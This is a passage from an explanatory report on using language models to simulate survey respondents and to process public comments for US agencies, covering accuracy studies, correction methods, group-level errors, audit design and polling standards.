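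The two studies probably disagree because their new questions differed in how closely they related to the information the models had about each person. Park and colleagues estimate that, even after they removed overlapping questions, the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for another four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about unfamiliar situations, such as an algorithm deciding whom to hire. Park and colleagues also found no improvement in predicting choices in economic games, which had little to do with the interviews. A difference in model quality is a less likely explanation, because Peng and colleagues tried several newer models without improving the results.

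Verasight designed its strongest pipeline, THESEUS, to give simulation the best possible chance. It started with 1,000 real census records and used about 15,000 interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, finances and news source. For each of 16 questions, GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each simulated respondent was to give each answer.

The topline error averaged 6.6 points. It was 2.1 points for Donald Trump's approval rating, which pollsters ask about constantly, but 12.8 for how much people had heard about an American strike in Venezuela. The errors for party groups were larger, averaging 10.4 points for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the topline error by just 0.1 points. Verasight reported results by race, age, education and party separately, so this test does not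 cover combined groups either.

THESEUS made Democrats and Republicans too similar, although most other studies found that models exaggerate party differences. The way Verasight built the profiles may explain this, though Verasight does not suggest it. It used separate statistical models to predict party, ideology and past vote from demographics and location. If nothing links those predictions, the simulated Republicans will include far too many liberals and Democratic voters. Such mismatches would pull both parties toward the middle.

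### Training models on survey answers

*Fine-tuning* gives a model further training on examples of a particular task. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on other participants' answers to the questions it would predict. When the model had each person's interview and survey answers, fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. With demographics alone, the fine-tuned model reached only 62.2%. Fine-tuning therefore did little for the short demographic personas that most silicon sampling uses.

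Similar gains were possible without a language model. A decision-tree method that used demographics and other survey answers got 72.6%, almost the same as Claude Opus 5.5 with the full profile. These figures cover all participants together.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for groups. Its model learned from several families of European surveys, without interviews or individual records. On questions held out from those families, its average total variation distance was 0.0449, compared with 0.0556 for the national survey average and 0.0509 for a statistical model based on demographics. Most prompted models in the earlier audits failed to beat the survey average.

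The advantage did not carry over to new questions, where the trained model's distance was 0.0468, compared with 0.0331 for Claude Opus 5.5 with only a few examples in its prompt. The headline results include no separate figure for combined groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* describes similar earlier research, in which fine-tuning on countries' answer distributions improved group estimates but did not generalise well.

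Training on past surveys is least useful for new events, when officials may most want a quick estimate. Verasight points out that fine-tuning a model for questions about such events would require running original surveys, which defeats the purpose of the simulation.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can predict a person's answers on some topics from their answers on others. Despite the title, all the answers came from one survey, a telephone poll of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 elections. Three open-weight models received each person's demographics and 28 answers, then predicted 14 more.

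The best language model got 52.1% of answers right. Always choosing the most common answer would have gotten 46.6% right, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, got 58.3% after training on about 960 respondents. The gap between the language models and the random forest was largest on whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification, where the language models averaged 23.3% and the random forest got 56.1%.

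The models also had the real national distribution of answers to every question they were predicting. This information would not exist for a question that no survey has asked, so the method could be less accurate there. Ku and colleagues evaluated the predictions by question and topic rather than by demographic group, so their results don't show whether the method helps with combined identities.

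### Correcting a model with a few real answers

Another option is to measure a model's error on a small human sample and subtract it. *Prediction-powered inference* is a formal version of this idea:

Estimate = model's average for many people + average of (real answer − model's answer) for a few people

Suppose a model predicts 70% support among 10,000 older renters whose profiles come from the census. A researcher interviews 100 other older renters and finds 56% support, while the model predicts 68% for those 100 people. The model is 12 points too high for them, so subtracting 12 points from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 58%.

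If the 100 people are a random sample of older renters, this correction removes the model's bias on average, however bad the model is. But a bad model saves very few interviews. With a very large number of profiles and the best possible weight on the model's predictions, n interviews are worth:

n ÷ (1 − r²)

Peng and colleagues found an average correlation (r) of about 0.20 between their digital twins' predictions and people's real answers. At that level, 100 interviews combined with the model's predictions would be worth 104 interviews alone. At a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth 133.

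Within a combined group, the correlation may be even lower, because everyone shares the traits that define the group. If the persona prompt contains only "renter" and "over 65", the model makes the same prediction for every older renter. That prediction then cancels out of the formula, leaving the average of the 100 real answers. The model helps only if it can use other information to distinguish one older renter from another.

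The human answers also have to come from the group whose opinions the researcher wants to estimate. If the model overstates support by 4 points in the general population but by 12 among older renters, a correction based on the general population leaves an 8-point error for older renters. Correcting for each trait separately can also fail. In the made-up example of race and gender at the start, a researcher who measured the model's error one trait at a time would find no error to correct.

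This brings back the shortage of respondents that simulation was meant to solve. A researcher could estimate the model's error for a small group by pooling data from larger ones, as MRP does with opinions. But that would work well only if the model's errors for separate traits added up predictably, and the evidence of collapse suggests that they often do not. These limits follow from the arithmetic, but a test on real combined groups is still needed to show how much the correction helps.

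### Reading real posts instead of inventing answers

A language model can also help with a poll by reading what real people have written. Cerina and Duch (2026), in *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*, sampled social media accounts that had posted about the main candidates before the 2020 presidential election. A model inferred each user's demographic traits and voting behavior from their posts. The researchers then used MRP to estimate opinion in each state, with an extra term to correct for the unusual mix of people who post about politics.

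The model's labels tended to agree with human raters' labels, and the state estimates were about as accurate as those of polling aggregators such as FiveThirtyEight. *PoSSUM* (2025), a related method, also sets quotas for different kinds of users so that the sample better matches the population.

This approach avoids one major source of error, because the model has to identify Black Republicans but does not have to predict their opinions. If it treats support for Trump as a sign that a user is white, it will count some Black Republicans as white Republicans. MRP cannot correct this, because it uses the labels as given. Cerina and Duch's evidence of accuracy is for whole states, and a state total can be correct even when the estimates for combined groups within it are wrong.

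## AI tools that stand between the public and government

The AI tools that US agencies describe in official documents mostly process what real people have written to the government. A model that summarises a comment has the writer's opinion in the text, while a model that simulates a respondent has to estimate it. Researchers have also studied software that would choose policies on a citizen's behalf.

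| Task | What the model receives | What it has to supply | A typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting and summarising comments | The words a person sent | A topic, a position or a shorter version | Missing or misstating an argument |
| Simulating respondents | A list of traits | An opinion | Giving a group views it does not hold |
| Acting for a citizen | The citizen's traits or past choices | A choice that counts as the citizen's own | Voting against the citizen's wishes |

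Nearly all the error rates in the earlier sections are for simulated respondents, so they do not measure how often a comment tool makes mistakes.

### How agencies process comments

When a US agency proposes a regulation, it publishes the text and invites comments, sometimes receiving thousands. Before AI, staff or contractors sorted the comments and passed them to subject experts. *Increasing Efficiency in Rule Making with Natural Language Processing*, an early federal attempt to automate the work, described the process as costly and different in every office. According to Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania quoted in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), agencies have been using AI on comments for years.

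The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tells commenters that it may use AI to pick out substantive comments, separate the arguments in them, sort those arguments by topic and summarise individual comments. It says that people draft the responses and base them on the comments themselves. Chemnick (2025), in *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*, reported that the agency might use the technology while repealing major climate rules.

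The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has listed three tools for reviewing public comments. HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule* describes a language model that worked on comments about Head Start, a federal programme for young children. The model tagged passages by topic, sentiment and intent, such as a question or a suggestion, and drafted a summary for each topic. Policy experts chose most of the topics and revised the summaries. HHS has since retired the tool. HHS's *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling to Automate Review* describes software at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that groups comments by topic, after which staff review every comment. HHS's *Review Regulatory Comments* describes a contractor's tool that the department's Medicare and Medicaid agency was only considering, and which it expected to cut review time by 25%.

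Some newer tools also classify commenters' positions. The CDC uses generative AI to label commenters as for, against or neutral, and the Transportation Department uses AI agents to sort comments and detect sentiment, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of a news report.

The Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has tested models on comments about environmental reviews. Its researchers divide the work into bracketing, which splits a letter into passages on one topic each, and categorization, which assigns a subject to each passage. PNNL (2024) proposed a workflow in which a model does both steps and experts then correct the results.

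Simply pasting comments into a chatbot did not work well. Raab, presenting the laboratory's later tool, CommentNEPA, lists the problems as inconsistent results, invented content and a risk of creating more work for experts. CommentNEPA breaks the job into smaller steps, including one that extracts each concern with a quotation. The quotation should make checking easier, because a reviewer can search for it in the original letter.

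How much an error matters also depends on what officials do with the output. Erickson (2026), in slides on AI and comment processing, quotes an interviewee who uses AI as "kind of like an indexing tool" to find passages and then reads the letters. A wrong label wastes some of that person's time, but an official who reads only the summary could miss a commenter's view entirely.

The British government has built a comparable tool, Consult, which groups responses to official consultations by theme. The Scottish Government used it in 2025 on a consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, and analysts compared its sorting with their own. Such a comparison measures overall agreement, but it would not show whether the mistakes affect some groups of respondents more than others unless the analysts also knew which groups the respondents belonged to.

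### CALLM, PCAT and the claim about seven agencies

Kim and colleagues begin their climate paper by claiming that at least seven federal agencies use AI tools to analyze public comments. They name two of the tools, the Energy Department's CALLM (Climate Action through Large Language Models) and the Interior Department's PCAT (Pragmatic Context Assessment Tool). They cite the whole 2024 federal inventory of AI uses as evidence, but don't list the seven agencies or the entries they counted.

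CALLM is a doubtful example because Kim and colleagues say it is for climate resilience planning, which need not involve public comments. PCAT is a better example, since they describe it as processing millions of comments submitted under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires environmental reviews of federal projects.

It is plausible that about seven agencies have used, tested or considered such tools, but the evidence doesn't show that seven use them now. The count reaches seven if the three HHS bodies are counted separately, along with the EPA, the Transportation Department, the Energy Department's laboratory and the Interior Department. It includes a retired tool, a tool under consideration and a laboratory's tests, and it accepts Kim and colleagues' account of PCAT without independent confirmation.

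The newest inventory, for 2025, lists 3,611 uses of AI, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The National Law Review describes one of them, an EPA tool for finding "substantive material" in comments, as not yet deployed. Many other entries are also plans or experiments. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from the official file, counts 1,040 deployed systems and 1,479 at the pre-deployment stage.

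Government Executive puts the number of agencies that report at 56, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts it at 41. A count of agencies with comment tools depends at least as much on how one defines a separate agency.

The inventory can also miss real use. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from OMB, the White House budget office, allows agencies to report many uses of off-the-shelf software collectively. An official's use of a general-purpose assistant to summarise comments might therefore have no separate entry. The Defense Department does not have to report. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026), entries typically describe a use in a single sentence. Such a short description rarely explains whether anyone reads the original comments.

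The government's testing requirements mostly do not cover comment tools either. Agencies must test and monitor systems that they designate as high-impact, and the EPA has not designated its comment tool as high-impact. The Department of the Interior's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* reports no high-impact systems. Under an earlier version of the rules, HHS classed its Head Start tool as affecting neither rights nor safety. Designating these tools as high-impact might not have produced much evidence anyway, because agencies gave no information about testing before deployment for 318 of the 445 high-impact systems in the 2025 inventory.

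### The duty to consider comments

The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to let the public comment on most proposed rules. The federal Chief Data Officers Council, in text that Sobieski reposted, says agencies are legally required to consider all relevant submissions and respond to those significant enough to require a change in the rule. The council adds that judging relevance and significance requires human review. The CDC's inventory entry describes manual review of comments as a legal requirement.

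It is less settled how much of the reading of public comments an agency may delegate to AI. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that existing law may already protect the public from careless use, because courts can overturn rules that an agency has not reasonably explained. Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. The memo also cites critics who expect an agency's engagement with comments to become superficial if AI both reads them and drafts the replies. In October 2025, a legal group for students sued the Education Department to make it disclose how it had used AI in rulemaking, after the department appeared to have used AI to review and answer comments.

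Some officials have wanted to automate far more. The Yale Journal on Regulation (2025) describes a proposal by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, to use AI for research, writing and comment analysis. DOGE promised that this would save 93% of working hours. The journal could not find out what happened to the proposal.

The legal duty depends on the content of comments, not on how many people hold each view. The EPA tells commenters that the process "is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment is often more informative than a thousand form letters. The gap, the main measure of error for simulated opinion, is the wrong test for a tool meant to find substantive arguments, because the tool could report the balance of opinion perfectly and still miss a comment that should have changed the rule.

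Overall accuracy can be just as misleading. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments, of which 50 raise a significant point. A tool that labels every comment "not substantive" is right 99.5% of the time and misses all 50. A better measure is recall:

Recall = significant comments the tool finds ÷ all significant comments

Recall can also differ between groups. If the tool finds 38 of 40 significant comments from organisations and 4 of 10 from individuals, its overall recall is 84%, but its recall for individuals is 40%.

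### Simulated voters and focus groups

The best-documented government uses are the federal comment tools described above, and none of them simulates people, as silicon sampling does. This is weak evidence about governments in general, because an inventory with one-line entries could easily miss a simulated poll that a consultant ran for an agency.

In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) describes focus groups of simulated voters as a tool political campaigns will soon use, and interviews two researchers about the risks. One of them, Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, has worked out rules for when a party should use these groups. He would let a party test a message on simulated voters if the decision is small and reversible, such as what to discuss in an internal meeting, but not if the party is deciding whether to join an alliance. He also would not use them to learn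 how voters understand an issue.

Novelli also bases his rules on how closely the simulation resembles real voters. He considers personas invented by a chatbot the weakest option and prefers a simulated population that matches the real distribution of traits. Karpas describes digital twins as the most accurate option, though costly and legally difficult. Peng and colleagues' results cast doubt on that ranking, because their detailed twins were barely more accurate than demographic personas. Matching the real distribution of traits doesn't correct errors in the simulated opinions either.

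The other researcher, Jennifer Stromer-Galley of Syracuse University, has a broader concern. If politicians learn from AI what the public supposedly thinks and then repeat it in their campaigns, they may help create the opinion they believe they have measured.

### Software agents that choose for citizens

"Augmented democracy" is the idea that each citizen could have a software agent to represent them on individual policies, instead of having to accept one party's whole programme. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested whether language models could do this. They used data from Brazucracia, an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election in which volunteers chose between pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The data contain 8,719 choices by 267 people among 67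 proposals.

The researchers fine-tuned six models on the choices of half the participants. Each prompt described a person's traits, such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation, and gave a pair of proposals. The models predicted the choices of the other half. Llama-2 was right 76.7% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models tended to beat a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's.

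These agents were less personal than the idea suggests, because the models had no data on the test participants' own choices and relied on each person's traits and other people's choices instead. This is close to silicon sampling with a fine-tuned model. An agent that learned from its owner's past choices might do better, but this test did not measure that.

All six models predicted liberals' choices more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and graduates' choices more accurately than those of people without a degree. The political difference remained when Gudiño and colleagues retrained the models on equal numbers from each group, so the larger number of liberals in the data does not explain it. The results for men and women varied by model. The researchers compared one trait at a time, so their figures do not show how well an agent would represent, say, a conservative woman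 without a degree.

Lower accuracy would weaken a group's influence even if the errors favoured neither side. If an agent chooses correctly with probability a, whichever option its owner prefers, then on average:

Recorded margin = (2a − 1) × real margin

Suppose 80% of the people in each of two groups prefer one proposal, a margin of 60 points. Agents that are right 77% of the time would record a margin of about 32 points for the first group, while agents that are right 65% of the time would record only 18 for the second. The second group would then carry less weight in the result, although both are equally united. The 65% figure is hypothetical, but the same calculation applies to any difference in accuracy.

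Gudiño and colleagues had more success at estimating the whole group's preferences. Adding model predictions to a random sample of participants gave a closer estimate of the preferences of all 267 than the sample alone. This use is more modest, since the estimate starts from real answers and a wrong prediction does not replace anyone's vote. The 267 volunteers were not a representative sample of Brazilians, and the researchers do not claim that the results describe the country.

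### Unequal errors in reading real text

Kim and colleagues argue that the compression they found in simulated answers could also distort AI summaries of public input, leading an agency to believe it has heard everyone when it has not. Their experiment can't establish this, because it gave the models no public comments to summarize. The researchers call for field studies of how agencies use these tools.

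Other research suggests that language models interpret some people's words less accurately than others'. Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, report that Ashwin and colleagues (2025) had language models label interview passages by theme or meaning, much as a comment tool does, and found that the errors correlated with the speaker's refugee status, gender and education.

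Errors of this kind can make groups appear to differ when they don't. Suppose 60% of both the graduates and the non-graduates who comment on a rule oppose it. A tool detects 95% of the opposing comments from graduates but only 80% of those from non-graduates, perhaps because non-graduates word their opposition less formally, and it labels the ones it misses as neutral. The agency would see 57% opposition among graduates and 48% among non-graduates. More comments would make this false 9-point difference look more certain.

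The interview finding is closer to what agencies do than any of the survey simulations, but it doesn't show how often an agency's tool would make mistakes, because interviews differ from written comments and an agency's experts may correct many of the mistakes. The summary by Wang, Guo and McCarty also doesn't give results for combinations of traits, such as female refugees with little schooling.

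Wang, Guo and McCarty's own experiment includes a combined group, though for a different task. They used language models to fill in missing answers from a survey of 946 Florida residents about preparing for Hurricane Milton in 2024. They defined people as "compound-vulnerable" if they met at least two of four criteria: having a low income, being a race other than white, renting, or having a health difficulty. The models' predictions for these people were systematically too low. Because the average for the whole sample could hide such errors, the researchers recommend reporting errors by subgroup whenever results like these inform policy. The test set included only 72 compound-vulnerable people, and the definition mixes groups as different as low-income renters and Black homeowners with health problems.

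A comment tool's judgments of tone might also match some readers' judgments better than others'. In the rating experiments by Occhipinti and colleagues, models without a persona rated texts more like white people did than like Black people did. Those experiments compared readers by race, not writers, so they are only indirect evidence that a sentiment tool would misread Black commenters.

### What an agency would have to record

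Agencies cannot easily check their tools for such errors, because they seldom know commenters' demographics. The standard form on Regulations.gov, the federal website for comments, has no fields for race, gender, age or education. It requires a name unless the person comments anonymously, and contact details and location are optional. An auditor could try to infer race from surnames and postcodes, but many Black and white Americans share surnames, and the errors in those guesses would also differ by group.

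Commenters choose to write, often because an organisation has asked them to, so they are not a representative sample of the public. Some comments may not express anyone's real view. Skerry describes how Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a rule on gas appliances after more than 20,000 AI-generated comments opposed it. A tool could therefore summarise every comment accurately and still misrepresent public opinion. Comparing its summary with a representative poll would not measure the tool's accuracy, because the two would differ even if the tool made no mistakes.

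Errors affecting combined groups are hard to detect because the samples are often small. Suppose a tool misses 10% of one group's significant arguments and 20% of another's. An auditor would need about 200 comments with such arguments from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If older Black women wrote 1% of such comments, the auditor would need about 20,000 to find 200 of theirs.

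An agency could check a tool by comparing its recall across individuals, organisations and anonymous commenters. This needs no new information, because the Regulations.gov form already separates the three groups. Organisations are more likely to have lawyers and technical staff, so a tool that treats formal language as substance would probably have higher recall for their comments.

For that comparison, the agency would have to keep the original comments, the tool's output, the model version, the prompt, and every correction staff made. It would also need people to read a random sample of comments without seeing the tool's labels. The sample must include comments the tool set aside, since reviewers who read only what it flagged cannot discover what it missed. Two people should read each comment, because experts also disagree about what is significant, and an auditor should not count all of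 that disagreement as the tool's error.

The agency could ask commenters a few voluntary questions about their race, gender, age or education after they submit. It would have to store the answers apart from the comments, which the EPA posts publicly along with any personal information in the text. Only some people would answer, and they might write differently from those who did not.

An auditor could also test the tool with pairs of comments that make the same argument. One version might use plainer language or mention that the writer is a Black woman who rents her home. If the topic, position or summary changes in a way that the added words do not justify, the tool is responding to the writer's style or identity. This test works as easily for combined identities as for single ones, and it doesn't depend on how many people from a group commented. But the auditor's rewritten comments may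 not resemble how people in that group write, so the agency would still need the sample of real comments.

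## What a wrong group estimate does to a decision

An easy way to check a simulated survey is to compare its topline with a real poll. That check can pass even if the figure for a small group is badly wrong. If a group makes up 5% of the population and the model overstates its support for a policy by 20 points, the topline moves by only one point:

Change in topline = group's share of population × error for the group = 0.05 × 20 = 1 point

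A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so nobody could tell that one-point error from chance. The next table uses the same formula in reverse to show how wrong the model would have to be about a group to move the topline by 3 points, if it were right about everyone else.

| Group's share of the population | Error that moves the topline by 3 points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 points |
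| 13% | 23 points |
| 5% | 60 points |
| 3% | 100 points |

In the last row, the model would have to estimate 100% support in a group where everyone objects. If a group is smaller than 3%, as many intersectional groups are, no error in its estimate is large enough to change the decision.

### When an error changes the outcome

Suppose an agency plans a new flood-protection charge and has money to consult only one group about it. It will choose a group in which most people object. The figures below are made up, and everyone in the example either supports the charge or objects to it.

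| Group | Real support | Model's estimate | Majority really objects | Gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older renters | 55% | 44% | No | Yes |
| Rural homeowners | 46% | 53% | Yes | No |

The error for rural homeowners is smaller, 7 points instead of 11, but it probably does more harm because a group that mostly objects is not consulted.

If real support among older renters were 75%, the same 11-point error would not change the decision, since the estimate of 64% would still be a majority. An error changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. Most studies report average errors, but an official cannot work out from those alone how many decisions would change, because that also depends on how many groups are close to the threshold.

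A real survey can also misjudge what the older renters think. If 55% support the charge, a random sample of 30 would wrongly show a majority objecting about 23% of the time. The risk falls to 13% with 100 people and 2% with 400. A model with an 11-point bias would be wrong nearly every time, however many simulated respondents the agency used.

The agency could also make its rule less sensitive to errors. If it spent $1,000 on consulting a group for each percent of its members who objected, the older renters would get $56,000 instead of $45,000. That $11,000 mistake is much smaller than giving them the whole budget.

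### Outreach, consultation and policy design

Kim and colleagues name three ways in which wrong group estimates could mislead government. Their experiment measured errors in simulated opinion. They did not study any agency's decisions, so their claims about how these errors could mislead government are arguments.

| Route | What could go wrong | What the experiment covers |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach | A campaign goes to the wrong people | Errors in simulated opinion, but no campaign |
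| Consultation | An agency thinks it has heard a group when it has not | Errors in simulated opinion, but no real comments |
| Policy design | A programme reflects preferences that a group does not hold | Errors in simulated opinion, but no programme |

They give the example of an outreach campaign that assumes women are always more concerned about the climate than men. They argue that it would miss conservative Black men, whose concern the models understated most, and put too much effort into groups whose concern the models overstated. Both predictions fit a campaign looking for supporters. A campaign to persuade sceptics would do the reverse and send conservative Black men too much material, because the models make them look less concerned than they are. The same error can therefore waste money on a group or exclude it, depending on the agency's aim. The estimate for very conservative Black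 men also probably comes from fewer than ten people, so it is too weak a basis for redirecting a real campaign.

In consultation, an agency that wrongly believes it has heard everyone has little reason to go back and ask the people it misread.

An error can remove a policy option before anyone debates it. If simulated responses wrongly suggest that older renters prefer a cash rebate to home repairs, the agency may consult real renters only about the size of the rebate, and their answers would not reveal the mistake.

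Opinion figures can spread, even to politicians, without anyone confirming that the respondents exist. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) reported in August that an organisation had admitted producing fake polls as a "short-term social experiment". At least one news outlet, some polling aggregators and a political candidate had shared them. AAPOR's statement does not mention AI or describe any decision that changed because of the polls.

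### Being counted wrongly and being spoken for

Kim and colleagues call the consultation problem procedural injustice. They draw on environmental justice research, according to which a decision's legitimacy depends partly on who takes part and how. In their view, a fair process must both invite people to participate and represent them accurately.

A group might object to a simulated consultation for two reasons. The agency may have got the group's views wrong, which a better model would fix. The agency also spoke for the group without asking it, and the group could object to that even if every estimate were correct.

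Most people would object if the government replaced an election with a model's predictions, even if the model could predict every vote perfectly. Voting gives people control over the result, including the chance to change their minds at the last moment. Consultation gives them less control, but they can still reject the options on offer, raise a problem the agency had not considered, and later hold officials to what they were told. If an agency relies on a model's estimate instead, older renters lose these opportunities even when the estimate is correct.

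A better objection to a pure simulation than that it doesn't ask every member of a group is that it gives none of them a chance to be heard. Ordinary polls don't ask everyone either, and a sample of 1,000 leaves out more than 99.99% of American adults. But in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on AI and polling, Courtney Kennedy, who leads the center's work on methods, explains that Pew selects home addresses at random so that nearly all US adults could end up in its surveys.

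Defenders of simulation can reply that the views of very small groups go unreported anyway. A careful pollster will not publish a percentage based on ten people, so an official may see only the national average, which hides any difference between the group and everyone else. A simulated estimate would at least draw attention to the group.

This is a good reason to find out more about the group, but a weaker reason to trust the estimate, since models often did worse than the overall average in the wider audits. AAPOR's task force on AI suggests in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) that simulated answers are likely to be less accurate for populations that cost more to reach, which are also the ones it is most tempting to simulate. It also suggests that simulated responses could help pollsters decide which groups need more real interviews.

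Those interviews can be expensive. An ordinary random sample would need about 40,000 people to include 400 members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. Pollsters can reduce that number by recruiting extra people from the group, but they have to find those people first.

### Officials' own guesses

The best argument for using simulated groups is that officials already often misjudge public opinion. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), Broockman and Skovron studied how 3,765 American politicians perceived their constituents' opinions on nine issues. In 2012 and 2014, state legislative politicians from both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans accounted for much of the error. This may be because Republican citizens had become especially likely to contact legislators.

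Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023) found a similar conservative bias among most of the 866 politicians they interviewed in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. In *Inaccurate Politicians* (2023), Walgrave and colleagues reported that politicians in those four countries were hardly better than ordinary citizens at estimating public opinion and also misjudged their own party's voters.

*The People Think What I Think* (Furnas and LaPira, 2024) studied unelected American elites, including civil servants and lobbyists. They were about as inaccurate, but their errors did not lean in one political direction. They tended to assume the public agreed with them. This finding may be more relevant to agencies, where civil servants do much of the interpreting of public opinion.

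These studies show that the alternative to a model is not perfect knowledge. They do not show that a model would be more accurate, because researchers tested the politicians and the models on different questions and populations. A fair comparison would work like this:

1. Choose a group and several questions that no pollster has asked it.
2. Record the officials' estimates, the model's estimates and a simple alternative, such as the national average.
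3. Interview a large enough random sample of the group.
4. Compare the errors, and count how often each method would have put the group on the wrong side of the decision threshold.

An even more useful test would show the model's estimate to a random half of the officials and measure whether their final judgments improve. A model can help even if it is no more accurate than they are. Suppose real support is 55%, an official guesses 40%, and the model's estimate is 63%. Their average is 51.5%, which is closer than either. If the model's estimate is 44% instead, the average is 42%, which is worse than the model alone and only slightly better than the official's guess. The benefit depends on whether the two errors go in opposite directions, which nobody can know without people's real answers.

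*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) uses part of this design. People tend to underestimate how many others support action on climate change, and the researchers asked models to predict the size of that error in 125 countries. They checked the predictions against a survey of 129,902 people and compared the models with simple regressions. The study did not test predictions for combined demographic groups or examine officials' misperceptions.

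### When a simulated group may be good enough

The rules for political parties that Claudio Novelli outlined in his interview with Karpas come from a longer paper, *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026). They depend first on the purpose of the focus group. If a party wants to learn how people form and justify their views, the rules require real people at every level of risk, because simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift out of character and lose minority viewpoints. If the party wants to compare messages or test a plan against different scenarios, the requirements depend on the consequences of a wrong result.

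| Purpose and risk | Example | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, internal learning only | Making a rough shortlist of slogans | Invented personas are acceptable |
| Testing, limited and reversible decisions | Scheduling or drafting an FAQ | Personas based on real data, preferably with a quick check by people |
| Testing, high stakes | Paid advertising or targeting voters | A check by people, then evidence from real people before launch |
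| Understanding how people reason, any risk | Learning why voters distrust a policy | A real focus group |

The paper illustrates the rules with an imaginary campaign. Simulated swing voters rank message A above B and C, but real voters in three focus groups respond most strongly to B and raise doubts about A that the simulation had not predicted. The party chooses B and uses another simulation to prepare for attacks on its cost. Because these results are invented, they are not evidence that the procedure works.

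Novelli and colleagues also worry that simulations are cheap enough for a faction within an organisation to keep commissioning them until one produced the result the faction wanted. To prevent this, they propose that one team commission a simulation and another interpret it, with an outside audit for high-stakes uses. They would ban some uses, such as refining disinformation or messages meant to stop people from voting.

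Over time, staff could also lose the skill of listening to real people. The paper compares this to other kinds of automation, where unused skills fade and are missing when something goes wrong. It acknowledges that a party that has never done this kind of research might gain from simulation.

The criterion in these rules is how closely a simulation is tied to real data. The detailed digital twins described earlier show that a close tie does not guarantee accuracy, so an agency would also need evidence that the simulation is accurate.

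Under these rules, the agency planning the flood charge could use simulated renters to shortlist versions of a leaflet. It would need at least to check the simulated answers against real ones before choosing which group to consult, because that choice affects the people left out. To find out why renters object, the agency would have to talk to them. Rothschild and colleagues are also most comfortable with preparatory uses, such as finding confusing wording or broken question sequences before a survey begins.

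### Measurement or forecast

Some of the disagreement about simulated opinion concerns what kind of claim it makes. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes a measurement, which has to refer to something that exists, from a forecast, which predicts something that has not happened yet. A forecaster can use economic growth and the president's approval rating to predict an election without interviewing voters, and the election result will show whether the method worked.

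Recht considers language models excellent at prediction and thinks the academic disputes are about measurement. But how well the models predict depends on the task. For example, Verasight found its simulation of the 2026 Senate races less accurate than polling averages. Recht also doubts that researchers have settled what polls measure, so surveying real people does not resolve the disputes about measurement.

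A model's estimate of what older renters thought of a flood charge last spring is best understood as a forecast of what a survey of them would find. A Senate forecast can be checked against the vote count, but no later event will reveal what the renters thought. An official can test the estimate only by carrying out the survey or by checking the model's record on similar questions for the same group.

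Treating the estimate as a measurement also makes it hard to combine with other evidence. The poll-averaging site 50+1 excludes simulated polls, partly because its models could not determine how much information those polls contain.

*Public Opinion in the Age of AI* raises the broader concern that replacing human answers with simulated ones could disconnect public opinion research from the public. This could happen gradually. If agencies ran fewer surveys because simulations seemed good enough, researchers would have fewer recent human answers and could miss changes in a group's opinions.

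### What professional standards require

Pew interviews only real people for its reports and uses simulated respondents only in experiments. Kennedy gives scientific reasons for this, including stereotyped answers and too little disagreement. Smith and colleagues also found especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Kennedy adds that asking real people would remain the point of polling even if AI learned to imitate them accurately. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago that runs large surveys, takes a similar position in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*.

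In *Artificial intelligence and the future of public opinion research*, published in *Nature*, Hillygus, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) treat the replacement of human respondents as a real risk. They also point out that survey research has adapted to new technology many times, and argue for a measured response. Rothschild and colleagues report no consensus on when, if ever, simulated answers can replace human ones.

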